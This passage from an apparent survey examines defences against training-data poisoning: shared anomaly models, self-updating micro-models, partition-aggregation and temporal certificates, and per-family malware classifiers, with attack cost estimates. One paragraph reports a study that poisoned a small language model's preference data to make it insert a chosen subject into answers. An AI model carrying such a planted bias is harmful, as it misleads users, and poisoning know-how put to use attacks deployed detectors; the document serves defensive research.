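The test shows that the exchange works when the other sites have already identified the attack, but not how often they would have. An attacker can evade the exchange in two ways. The easier one for an attacker with a single target seems to be to poison that site and send nothing to the others. The other sites' abnormal models then won't contain the attack, unless it shares enough byte sequences with something else they have removed.

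The other way is to poison every site in the group for the whole training period. Cretu and colleagues consider this difficult because the attacker would have to identify all the members and would need considerable resources, such as many source addresses. Ciocarlie discusses an attacker with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which by one estimate she cites could include up to 350,000 machines. She argues that the attack would still take significant resources and that the sites might notice the same addresses appearing at several of them.

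The attack could require little traffic, however. With 100 slices and V = 0.35, an attacker has to poison 65 slices per site. If one packet per slice is enough, poisoning 50 sites takes about 3,250 packets, and a large botnet could send each from a different machine. Finding out which sites belong to the group and how each divides its traffic is probably harder.

A dishonest member of the group could also cause many false alerts at another site. Under the indirect method, a match with one site's abnormal model is enough to remove a packet, so the member could submit an abnormal model full of the other site's ordinary traffic. Cretu and colleagues leave this problem out of scope, although they mention reputation systems as a possible defence. They also suggest sending a packet to the shadow server when the local model and another site's abnormal model disagree, which would prevent many wrongful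 removals but require more computation.

### Replacing old micro-models as traffic changes

The 2008 system trains its detector only once, so the detector becomes outdated as the server's legitimate traffic changes. Someone must also choose the slice length and V. A follow-up, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, by Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, automates both choices and keeps the detector up to date.

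To set the slice length, the system measures the new byte sequences in each ten-minute window as a share of all distinct sequences seen so far in the slice. When this share levels off, the system starts a new slice. Slices averaged about 2 hours and 20 minutes on both www1 and lists.

To set V, the system uses only the packets that at least one micro-model labels abnormal. It chooses the V that maximises p(V) − V, where p(V) is the share of these packets that a threshold of V would admit. This favours a low threshold that still admits most of them. The chosen V was 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists.

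With both settings automated, Anagram detected 93% of the attacks on www1 with 0.16% false positives, compared with 100% and 0.10% for the best hand-picked settings. On lists, the automatic and hand-picked settings gave the same results. This partly answers the concern about choosing V with knowledge of the attacks. But the automatic settings depend on unlabelled traffic, so an attacker might shift them by sending many unusual packets.

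The updated system keeps 25 micro-models, which cover about 75 hours. Each new micro-model replaces the oldest, and the system then repeats the vote and trains a new final detector. An update took a little over six minutes on www1, far less than the length of a slice.

Updating made little difference over the original 500 hours, when the traffic changed little. On www1, it raised detection from 95% to 98% with almost the same false-positive rate. On lists, detection stayed at 100%, but the false-positive rate doubled from 0.13% to 0.26%.

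The benefit of updating was clearer on traffic collected months later from www1. Both detectors' alert rates rose at first. The updated detector's rate then fell back below 1%, while the other's stayed at about 7%. This comparison covers only alert rates, so it shows that the updated detector adapted to the new traffic but not how many attacks it still caught.

The shorter memory also makes a persistent attack quicker. With three-hour slices and V = 0.35, an attacker has to poison 65 of the original 100 micro-models, which takes about 195 hours, or eight days. With 25 micro-models, the attacker has to poison only 17, which takes about 51 hours. A new kind of legitimate traffic has to pass the same test, so the detector with 25 micro-models may raise alerts about it for roughly two days before accepting it. Choosing the number of micro-models is therefore the same trade-off as choosing between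 the fast and slow spam filters.

Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot tell a legitimate change from a lasting attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. They add that the attacker would have to know or guess how quickly the system adapts. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) studies a related attack, in which harmless-looking samples gradually change what a detector accepts.

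Evidence from outside the traffic may help, and the follow-up proposes using the server's error messages and reports from other sites. Ciocarlie later tested the error messages on about 85 hours of traffic from www1. Treating every request that produced an error as abnormal and excluding it from the training data reduced false alerts from 181 to 120. But, as she notes, a server may respond normally to a successful attack, so its error messages would not reveal a persistent attack of that kind.

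## Partitioned training data and guarantees against a counted number of poisoned examples

The vote among time-sliced micro-models removes an attack only if the clean micro-models recognise it as abnormal, which nobody can guarantee in advance. A vote on predictions can avoid this condition. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data among many classifiers so that one planted example can affect only one of them. For each prediction, the operator can then calculate a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction cannot change unless the attacker poisons more than a stated number of training examples.

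### The method and its proof

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) has three steps.

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each training example to one of k parts.
2. The operator trains one classifier on each part.
3. For a new item, every classifier casts one vote, and the class with the most votes wins. Classes have numbers, and the lower number wins a tie.

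The classifiers are experts with equal and permanent weights, so their past errors have no effect on the vote.

The hash must depend only on the example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. If the operator assigned messages to parts in rotation as they arrived, one extra message at the start would move every later message to a different part and could change all k classifiers. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same classifier. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

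For the proof, suppose an attacker inserts one example. It enters only one part, so the other k − 1 parts are unchanged and their classifiers vote as before. Deleting an example also changes only one part. With a total of r insertions and deletions, the attacker can therefore change at most r votes.

The proof allows the attacker to choose how each affected classifier votes. The most damaging choice is to move votes from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two each time. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, then after r changes the winner still has at least a − r and the runner-up has at most b + r. The prediction therefore survives as long as

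a − r > b + r, or **r < (a − b)/2.**

If the two sides are equal, the outcome depends on the tie rule. With more than two classes, the operator repeats the calculation for every rival class and takes the smallest result.

For example, suppose 50 spam filters vote 38 to 12 that a message is spam. After 12 changed votes the count is 26 to 24, and after 13 it is 25 to 25. If ties go to spam, the prediction survives 13 planted messages, and if ties go to legitimate mail, it survives 12. Altering an existing message counts as two changes, because the old version may be in one part of the training data and the new version in another, so the prediction survives only six altered messages under either tie rule.

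The certificate does not require a clean training set. If the training data contain at most 12 planted messages, the 38 to 12 vote gives the same answer as it would have without them. That answer may still be wrong, because 38 filters can make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to an attack.

### The price in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a prediction that is correct and certified.

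| Data set and number of parts | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived by half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB, 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB, 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

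Levine and Feizi describe these certificates as the first against arbitrary insertions and deletions. On MNIST, 509 images are about 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, nine images are about 0.02%, a far smaller share than an attacker on an open mail system could supply.

A certificate can never exceed k/2, where k is the number of parts, so a large certificate needs many parts. Going from 50 to 250 parts on CIFAR-10 raises this limit from 25 images to 125, but it also shrinks each classifier's training set from about 1,000 images to 200. The classifiers then disagree so often that the typical certificate falls from nine images to five.

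*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) proposes estimating how many parts an operator can split the training data into by dividing the size of the data set by the number of examples needed to train an adequate model. By this estimate, a company with 50,000 labelled messages, whose filter needs about 1,000, could run about 50 filters without losing much accuracy.

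The guarantee reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change labels but not the examples themselves. Every classifier can then be trained on the whole training set without labels, using only the labels from its own part. Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using this variant with 1,000 parts, and the guarantee held for half the test images against 392 changed labels. A spam filter doesn't meet the condition, because spammers write the messages.

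Later work has improved the certificates moderately. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller pieces and trains each classifier on several of them, so the classifiers' training sets overlap. At the same clean accuracy, this raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyses the classifiers' internals to calculate how much label poisoning the ensemble withstands, whereas DPA assumes that a single planted example gives the attacker full control of a classifier.

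Sparse data remain difficult to defend by partitioning. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. To defend against false labels and false links together, the method can divide the data into only about ten parts, and it can then certify almost no predictions against even one poisoned label or link.

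### Certificates compared with actual attacks

Because DPA's certificate assumes the worst about every affected classifier, a prediction without a certificate may still be hard to change. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports two results on MNIST that show this. With 1,200 parts and 600 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set, the finite aggregation method certified none of the test images. Yet the best known attack on overall accuracy, with 3% of the data poisoned, only reduced an ordinary undivided network from over 99% accuracy to about 90%. The 0% is partly due to the ceiling on certificates, since under plain DPA even a unanimous vote of 1,200 classifiers can be certified against at most 600 changes.

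Similarly, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that altered 10% of the human preference data used to train a small language model, to insert a chosen subject into its answers. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% of the time against a vote of 20 models. Under DPA's rule, a vote of 20 could certify at most ten changed examples, so the certificate does not explain this result. But such tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried, and a better attack might do more damage.

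### Attacks on many predictions at once

DPA certifies each prediction separately, as if the attacker could choose new poisoned examples for every test item. But the attacker has only one training set to poison, so the same examples must work against every target. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate how many predictions a single attack can change at once.

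Suppose five filters, A to E, classify three messages, and the attacker can plant one example. Each message gets the correct label by three votes to two. A, B and C are right about the first message, C, D and E about the second, and A, B and D about the third. Changing one correct vote would reverse any of these results, so certifying each prediction separately guarantees none of them. But no filter votes correctly on all three messages, so at least one prediction stays correct whichever filter the attacker poisons. The collective certificate is therefore one out of three.

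For a real system, Chen and colleagues write the problem as an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for each training example and a limit on how many can be yes. The goal is to change as many predictions as possible. Solving it exactly is too slow for large test sets, so they split the test items into small batches, solve each batch separately and add up the changed predictions. The total can overstate the damage but never understate it, so the certificate remains valid.

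Chen and colleagues also examine bagging, a common method that trains each classifier on a random sample of the data, so one example can enter many samples. If 50 filters each train on a random half of the mail, an average message reaches 25 of them, and one or two well-chosen messages reach more than half. No collective certificate is possible once the attacker can poison that many messages. They propose hash bagging, which uses hash functions to limit how many samples each example can enter. If each message reaches at most two of 100 filters, an attacker needs at least 26 messages to reach more than half.

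A collective certificate suits an operator who cares about overall accuracy. A firm whose rival wants to block a single bid needs the separate certificate for the message carrying that bid, because knowing that most other mail is safe would not help.

### When poisoned messages are cheap

All of these certificates protect against a limited number of poisoned examples, so they help only if the attacker has difficulty supplying more. With 50 filters, 26 planted messages can in the worst case reverse even a unanimous vote. An attacker who knows the hash can vary a harmless word until a message falls into the desired part. An attacker who doesn't know it would still reach about 43 of the 50 parts on average with 100 messages.

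The worst case is plausible for a dictionary attack, because partitioning spreads the attack messages across the filters without reducing their average share of the training data. If the company trains on 10,000 messages, each of the 50 parts has about 200, and on average two of those are among the 100 attack messages. That is about 1%, the same share that stopped an undivided SpamBayes from recognising much of the legitimate mail.

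ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* mentions an attacker who buys web domains from which others collect training data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker can pose as many different users or keep posting new material online, so they limit the attack by time and allow any number of poisoned examples within that limit.

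Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attacker plants messages in March, April and May, and the company collects data until the end of August, the earliness is six months and the duration is three. The method assumes that the attacker cannot forge dates. An attacker can choose when to send a message, or block a clean one and resubmit it later, but cannot make a message from May look like one from January.

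Temporal aggregation is a defence in which the operator trains a new classifier in each period on the data from the last n periods, and the latest k classifiers take a plain vote. This resembles the vote among micro-models, but here the classifiers vote on the final prediction, and the operator can prove how long an attack each prediction withstands.

The earliness proof follows the one for DPA. An attack that began t months ago can affect only the last t monthly classifiers. The operator assumes that all t vote for the rival class and checks whether the original winner still leads. With 24 classifiers in full agreement, the prediction survives an attack that began 11 months ago, or 12 if ties go to the original winner.

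Duration is harder to certify because the attack may fall anywhere in the two years. Suppose each of 24 classifiers is trained on one month of data, the 20 oldest vote for spam, the four newest vote against, and ties go to spam. An attack with an earliness of 12 months can affect only the 12 newest classifiers. Four of these already vote against spam, so the attack can change at most eight votes, and the prediction survives with a 12–12 tie. But a nine-month attack that ended before the four newest classifiers' data began could change nine votes, leaving 11 for spam and 13 against. This prediction therefore survives an earliness of 12 months but a duration of only eight.

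Longer training periods weaken the duration certificate further. If each classifier trains on three months of data, one poisoned month is in the training data of three classifiers, and an attack lasting t months can affect t + 2 of them.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, dated from February 2012 to December 2017. The classifiers assigned each headline to one of 41 categories and were trained only on headlines from earlier months. The first 36 months served only as training data, which left 91,329 headlines for testing. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. With 24 one-month classifiers, a sizeable share of the predictions withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months, with a small loss of accuracy. The defence takes little computation, since the operator trains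 only one new classifier a month.

However, as with the micro-models, a longer memory delays the response to real changes. If the staff start reporting a newsletter they once wanted, the newer of 24 monthly filters may take about a year to outvote the older ones. Throughout that year, the outdated prediction can still have a valid certificate.

When Wang and Feizi trained a single classifier on the latest 12 months of HuffPost data instead of the latest month, its overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But its accuracy on world news fell from 59.0% to 25.6%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52.3% to 62.3%. A small drop in overall accuracy may therefore hide large drops on subjects that change quickly.

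### An attacker who adapts during training

A DPA certificate holds whichever examples the attacker plants, as long as their number stays within a fixed limit. A classifier that learns from an endless stream will eventually receive more planted examples than any such limit allows. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) instead allow the attacker a fixed share of the stream and bound the average damage over the long run. Their certificate covers a single learner that updates after every example, rather than a vote among several models as in DPA.

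Before each update, the attacker sees the current model and prepares a poisoned example. The learner receives that example with a fixed probability e and an ordinary one otherwise. The attacker must choose from a bounded set, for instance because the operator rejects extreme values. For example, suppose a learner estimates an average by moving a small step towards each new value. If 5% of the values are the attacker's and none can be more than 10 units from the true average, the attacker can shift the estimate by 0.5 units in the long run by always sending the most extreme value.

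For less obvious attacks, Bose and colleagues need a bound that holds for every strategy. Let H be the harm that the current model causes, such as its error, and let V be any function that assigns a number to each possible model. Suppose that for every model and every permitted poisoned example,

H now + expected V after the next update − V now ≤ B.

Then the long-run average harm is at most B. When we sum the inequality over many updates, each V after one update cancels against the V before the next, so only the first and last values remain. If V is bounded, their difference becomes negligible when divided by the number of updates. Bose and colleagues prove the result through linear programming and search for the V that gives the smallest B.

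The search is practical only for simple models, and they run it on estimating averages and on linear classifiers. They use the certificate to choose settings, such as the learning rate, that balance ordinary accuracy against the damage an attacker could do. In one test, they tuned the settings on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then trained a classifier to separate 1 from 7 with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. They ran similar tests on photographs and clothing images. The losses from three kinds of attack stayed below the certified limit, which is consistent with the proof.

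Unlike the temporal certificate, this one covers an attacker who never stops. But it assumes that ordinary examples always come from the same distribution, so it does not cover concept drift. It also limits only average harm, so an attack on one important message could fit within that limit. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

### Partitioned ensembles against false labels

Two experimental studies tested smaller ensembles on far more poisoning than any certificate would cover. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) divided data among 3 to 21 random forests, each itself a vote among decision trees, and then flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples. The table shows the accuracy of malware detection on a data set of Android apps.

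| Number of forests | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| 9 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 93.7% |
| 21 | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.2% |

Dividing the data among 21 forests lowered performance by less than two percentage points without an attack and raised it by about 20 when 35% of the labels were flipped. A certificate for 21 forests could cover at most ten flipped labels, whereas 35% of this training set is about 4,060 labels. The gain probably comes from the randomness of the flips, since each forest learns different mistakes and the vote cancels many of them.

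Anisetti and colleagues also added a step that DPA lacks. After hashing, they dealt out the examples from each part to the forests in turn, which kept the training sets equal in size. A flipped label still affects only one forest, because their hash ignores labels. But an inserted example could shift others to different forests, so the proof for insertions no longer applies.

Attackers who choose which labels to flip are harder to resist. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) flipped 2% to 11% of the labels. They chose examples of the class the attacker wanted to hide, close to either the boundary between the classes or the centre of the other class. They measured recall, the share of that class that the system still detected, for ensembles of 3 to 33 models.

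They also compared hashing with a method that estimates how suspicious each example is and sends the most suspicious ones to a single model, so that they affect only one vote. On the Spambase collection of emails, an undivided model had an average recall of 0.804. Hashing improved on this by 0.014 and the best version of the risk-based method by 0.020. The risk-based ensembles were on average slightly worse than the undivided model when the attacker flipped at most 5% of the labels. These results may overstate the risk-based method's benefit, because Bena and colleagues set its thresholds separately for each attack.

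On Musk2, a data set about molecules, partitioning lowered average recall from 0.793 for the undivided model to 0.722 for the ensembles, even when Bena and colleagues gave the system the exact set of false examples so that it could place them as well as possible. Anisetti and colleagues had found a small benefit on the same data with random label flips. When 10% of the labels were flipped, nine forests had 90.7% accuracy and one forest had 88.4%.

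Bena and colleagues attribute the poor result to the structure and size of the data set. The molecules form roughly three clusters, and the attacks concentrated on one or two of them, so separating the false examples left most models with little to learn from in those clusters. The training set also had only 1,525 examples, or about 46 per model in an ensemble of 33.

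## One malware classifier for each family

*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) proposes using one classifier for each class of unwanted activity. This divides the malicious examples by type, whereas hashing assigns training examples to classifiers without regard to their content. Two of the paper's nine authors, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar, had also worked on the 2010 Berkeley proposal.

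The experiments use malware, or malicious software, which antivirus companies sort into families of programs with something in common, such as code. A typical machine-learning detector uses a single classifier to label every program malicious or benign. The proposed system instead has one classifier for each family and combines their outputs.

The design is meant to isolate families from one another, so that bad training data in one does not damage detection of the others. It is also meant to be responsive, with the system adapting as operators continue to correct the training set.

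### Tracing a poisoned batch

In *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Baqazi describes two ways to train a family's classifier. The one-vs-all method trains the classifier for family A to separate A from everything else, including other malware, while the one-vs-good method trains it to separate A only from benign programs. One-vs-good should isolate the families better, because no family's classifier trains on samples from another family.

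Suppose an app store trains its detector on 5,000 benign apps and 1,000 malicious ones, 850 from family A and 150 from family B. The detector gives each feature of an app a raw score, calculated as SpamBayes does for a word but with malicious apps in place of spam. A score above 0.5 suggests malware.

All B apps read the user's text messages so that they can steal bank codes. No A apps read text messages, but 10% of benign apps do. Another 10% of benign apps contain a popular map library, which no malware uses. A fifth of the apps in each family download extra code after installation, compared with 2% of benign apps. The table shows how three batches of planted apps change the score of one feature when the family classifiers use one-vs-good training.

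| Planted apps | Feature scored | Single classifier | A's classifier | B's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 labelled A that do not read text messages | Reads text messages | 0.60 to 0.48 | 0, unchanged | 0.91, unchanged |
| 600 labelled A that contain the map library | Contains the map library | 0 to 0.79 | 0 to 0.81 | 0, unchanged |
| 1,500 labelled benign that download code | Downloads code | 0.91 to 0.45 | 0.91 to 0.45 | 0.91 to 0.45 |

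Giving each family its own classifier protects against the 600 apps that do not read text messages. These apps reduce family B's share of the malware from 15% to about 9%, so reading text messages becomes rarer among malicious apps than among benign ones. A single classifier then treats B's most distinctive behaviour as slight evidence that an app is harmless. B's own classifier does not change because it never trains on these apps.

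The apps with the map library cause nearly the same false alarms in both designs. If the store blocks every app that any family classifier flags, a false alarm from A's classifier is a false alarm from the whole system. Separate classifiers help only with the repair, because the operator can see that the false alarms come from A's classifier and switch it off for retraining while B's keeps working. If one classifier covered every family, switching it off would leave the store with no detection.

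Isolating the classifiers does not protect them against the 1,500 benign apps, because every classifier trains on the same benign data. Splitting those data among the classifiers would confine a handful of planted apps to a few classifiers, but a large batch would make up about the same share of every part, as in the dictionary attack on partitioned spam filters.

One-vs-all training weakens isolation even between malware families, because each family's classifier uses the other families' apps as negative examples. If the attacker plants 600 apps from family A that read text messages, that feature's score in family B's classifier falls from 0.92 to 0.85. The drop is small in this example, but a larger batch would lower the score further.

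### Responsiveness and the two experiments

In Baqazi's slides, responsiveness requires the model in use at time t to correctly label the examples it has learned from. According to the slides, designers overlook this condition because a classifier that fits its training data perfectly may do badly on new data, and because some training labels are unreliable. Baqazi suggests wrapping the learning algorithm in a blacklist and a whitelist, so that the system follows an operator's ruling on a program if there is one and otherwise uses the classifier.

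A list entry probably covers little more than the program the operator examined, and an attacker can release a slightly altered copy, so the correction has to enter the training set as well. An operator's mistake also does more harm in a list than in the training set. One wrong whitelist entry is enough to let a malicious program through, whereas a wrong label is only one of thousands that the classifier learns from.

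Kantchelian and colleagues used malware samples with known dates of appearance. In one experiment, they split the data at mid-April into two periods with 60,000 malware samples each. They trained support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. They tried a range of settings, kept the false-positive rate below 1% and calculated performance in two ways. In their slides, they conclude that tests of security systems should respect the order in which samples appeared and avoid random cross-validation, which mixes old and new samples. With random cross-validation, a classifier may train on samples from a malware campaign that are newer than the samples it has to classify.

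In the other experiment, they kept the most recent samples as a fixed test set and trained SVMs without regard to chronological order, again with a false-positive rate below 1%. Baqazi again concludes that a measure of a detector's accuracy has to account for drift and the order of samples.

Both experiments are about how drift affects malware detection in general. Neither compares family classifiers with a single classifier under poisoning, so the case for isolation depends on the argument about which data each classifier receives.

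### Experts that may abstain

The regret bound from the earlier sections is a poor fit for family classifiers because it compares the combination with one expert over all rounds. A classifier that recognises only family A would do very badly by that standard, since it misses all other malware. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire, Singer and Warmuth, 1997) solves this problem by allowing experts to abstain. It calls such experts specialists, and describes them as awake when they make a prediction and asleep when they do not.

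In each round, an adversary chooses which specialists are awake and what they predict. The learner then does the following.

1. It averages the predictions of the awake specialists, weighted by their current weights.
2. When the label arrives, it multiplies each awake specialist's weight by the probability that the specialist gave to the correct label, divided by the probability that the combination gave to it.
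3. It leaves the weights of the sleeping specialists unchanged.

For example, suppose the specialists for families A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On a new program, C is asleep, A gives a 90% probability of malware, and B gives 30%. The combined prediction is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3)/0.8, or 67.5%. If the program is malicious, A's weight rises to 0.67 and B's falls to 0.13. Their total is still 0.8, and C's weight remains 0.2.

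The guarantee uses the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A specialist starts with weight 1/N, where N is the number of specialists, and its weight can never exceed 1. All its multiplications together can therefore raise its weight by a factor of at most N. Taking logarithms gives, for any specialist A,

**combination's loss while A is awake ≤ A's loss while A is awake + ln N.**

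This is a special case of a theorem that Freund and colleagues prove for any fixed mixture of specialists. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, gives another explanation of why the rounds when an expert is asleep don't affect the comparison. If a sleeping expert copies the combined prediction of the awake ones, its loss in that round equals the combination's, and the two cancel.

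Freund and colleagues also give a version for expected errors. If a specialist classifies 1,000 programs and gets 30 of them wrong, the combination is expected to make at most about 39 errors on those programs with 10 specialists, and about 49 with 581. The learning rate, which sets how strongly an error reduces a specialist's weight, is 0.5 in both cases. The guarantee holds for every specialist at once, including those for rare families, whereas a bound on total errors could be met even if the combination missed every program in a rare family.

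However, the guarantee for a specialist covers only the rounds in which it makes a prediction. Suppose A's classifier predicts only when it recognises a program as A. If an attacker alters an A program until the classifier no longer recognises it, the classifier abstains and incurs no loss, and the bound for A does not count the missed program. If every other specialist also abstains, the algorithm has no predictions to combine.

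A general malware-or-benign classifier that makes a prediction on every program would fill this gap. The combination would then do nearly as well as the general classifier over all programs, and nearly as well as each specialist on the programs where that specialist makes a prediction. The general classifier could also outvote a specialist with a record of false alarms, which is impossible under a rule that blocks every program flagged by any classifier. As with the other bounds, all of this assumes that the labels used for scoring are correct.

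### Whether a family is the right unit

Per-family classifiers make most sense if the programs in a family resemble one another and change little over time. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) tested this in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, using more than 3,500 samples from three families of Windows malware: Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient. Malware authors often pack their programs, encrypting or compressing the code so that each copy looks different. The researchers counted pairs of consecutive instructions in unpacked samples.

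They then measured how similar each sample was to an early member of its family. To check the method, they applied it to versions of a program called Agobot to which other researchers had added one function at a time. Similarity fell steadily, as expected. In the three real families, similarity did not fall, and the samples formed several flat bands at different levels. Retraining also made little difference. An SVM that separated malware from benign files was 99.87% accurate when trained on older samples and 99.95% when trained on newer ones.

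Near-duplicates may partly explain the stability. Three creation times account for 1,548 of the roughly 1,900 Agent samples, and Singh and colleagues think that many samples were originally the same program, packed in different ways. They also warn that three families cannot represent malware in general.

The bands suggest that each family contained several different kinds of program throughout the period. *On temporal population drift in malware families*, by the same researchers, found such bands in all six families it studied and suggests that they may be subfamilies that evolve independently. A classifier for the Agent family may therefore have to learn several kinds of program that have little in common besides the family name.

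Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, found much more drift. They studied Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and trained an SVM on the first six months. To find out where it failed, they trained a second classifier for each later month, adding half of that month's apps to the training data, and tested both classifiers on the other half. Benign apps contributed little to the gap in performance between the two. Most of it came from the malware families Dnotua, which was absent from the early data, and Airpush, which was present but changed.

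Chow and colleagues also trained a separate one-vs-good classifier for each of the five largest families, using only that family and benign apps. They trained Dnotua's classifier on months 31 to 37, when the family was common, and the others on the first six months. The table shows the share of each family that each classifier detected in later months. These results test fairly directly how family classifiers age, although without an attacker who poisons the data.

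| Classifier trained on | Dowgin | Dnotua | Kuguo | Airpush | Revmob | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowgin | 84.0% | 1.1% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Dnotua | 54.1% | 98.7% | 41.1% | 16.6% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Kuguo | 61.2% | 1.2% | 36.8% | 19.0% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Airpush | 2.9% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 51.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Revmob | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 11.3% | 100% | 0.4% |

The Revmob and Dnotua families suit the design well because their classifiers detected nearly all later samples. Revmob's classifier relied on web addresses that stayed the same for years. Airpush's classifier missed almost half of the later samples because the features that identified the family had changed. If it were used as a specialist that can abstain, its bound would still look good, because it would have abstained on the samples it missed.

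Kuguo's classifier detected only 36.8% of later Kuguo apps, while Dowgin's detected 93.7% of the same apps. For a classifier, the two families seem closer to one group, even though antivirus companies name them separately. An operator could use a table like this to decide which families to merge, and could split a family like Agent where its samples form separate groups.

The results for Dnotua also show how isolation can help when the data are clean. When Chow and colleagues added recent apps to the single classifier's training data, the classifier gave much more weight to googletagmanager.com, the address of a common tracking tool. Most Dnotua apps contain this address, but so do more than a third of benign apps. With a separate classifier for each family, only Dnotua's would need to rely on the address.

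False alarms are a larger problem for the design. If the rates in the last column applied to the same set of benign apps, a store that blocked every app flagged by any of the five classifiers would block between 3.8% and 12.2% of benign apps, depending on how much the false alarms overlapped. If the store used 581 classifiers and each independently flagged 0.1% of benign apps, it would block about 44% of them.

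The two studies differ in platform, features and results, so they do not give a general rate of drift within families. A newer study, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), covers more than a decade of Android apps and tests detectors with and without retraining. It divides the apps by year, and comparing years does not by itself show whether it makes sense to train a separate classifier for each family.

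### New families and the labels they need

A new malware family has no classifier of its own. In the tests by Chow and colleagues, the four family classifiers trained on the early data would together have detected at most 2.5% of Dnotua apps, though the single classifier also missed many of them. An operator with only family classifiers has nothing designed to detect unfamiliar malware, which is another reason to keep a general classifier.

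Abstention makes it easier to add a specialist later, because an unbuilt classifier can count as abstaining. The operator can reserve 1,000 places at the start, each with equal weight, and fill one whenever a new family appears. For the specialist that makes 30 errors on 1,000 programs, the limit on the combination's errors rises from 39 with ten places to about 50 with 1,000. The operator can then add specialists without restarting the combining rule and losing the existing specialists' records.

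Labels are harder to supply for family classifiers than for a single classifier, because each malicious program must be labelled with its family as well as marked as malicious. One public collection of 57,293 Windows malware samples from 2019 and 2020 contains 581 families, an average of about 99 samples each, but malware is usually spread very unevenly across families. Chow and colleagues found 177 families in their Android data but limited their analysis to five because a few families made up most of the malware. It may be most practical to build classifiers for the large families and leave the small ones to a general classifier.

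Family names are also less certain than the label "malicious". Singh and colleagues note that two analysts may put the same sample in different families. Chow and colleagues took their names from the verdicts of antivirus engines, whose reliability a later section discusses. Mistakes in these names can undermine isolation, because if an attacker gets poisoned samples filed under several families, the classifier for each of those families trains on them.

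Chow and colleagues assume that correct family labels are available every month, which is reasonable for analysing old data but, as they acknowledge, rarely true of a working system. They trained their Dnotua classifier on about six months of labelled samples. An operator who waited that long would have only the general classifier to protect against the new family in the meantime.

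## A fast and a slow learner facing real and faked drift

A classifier that learns from each example as it arrives can adapt without waiting months for a new training set, but an attacker can also change it quickly. Online gradient descent, a common method, keeps one weight per feature and, after each labelled example, moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the classifier's loss on that example. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

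### How quickly poisoning moves a single learner

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) attacked such classifiers on streams of 400 examples, including handwritten digits and emails. Their attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter a limited number of examples. The best of the attacks that exploited the stream's order did more damage than attacks that ignored the order or only flipped labels.

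The best point in the stream to attack depended on the learning rate. If the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, and the attacker only wanted to ruin the final classifier, the attacks mostly altered examples near the end, when few clean examples remained to undo the damage. If the rate fell quickly, they altered examples at the start, where the steps were largest. Learners with a quickly falling rate were the most vulnerable, probably because a few early examples largely determined their weights. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the weights over the latter half of the stream so far, but they did not test this.

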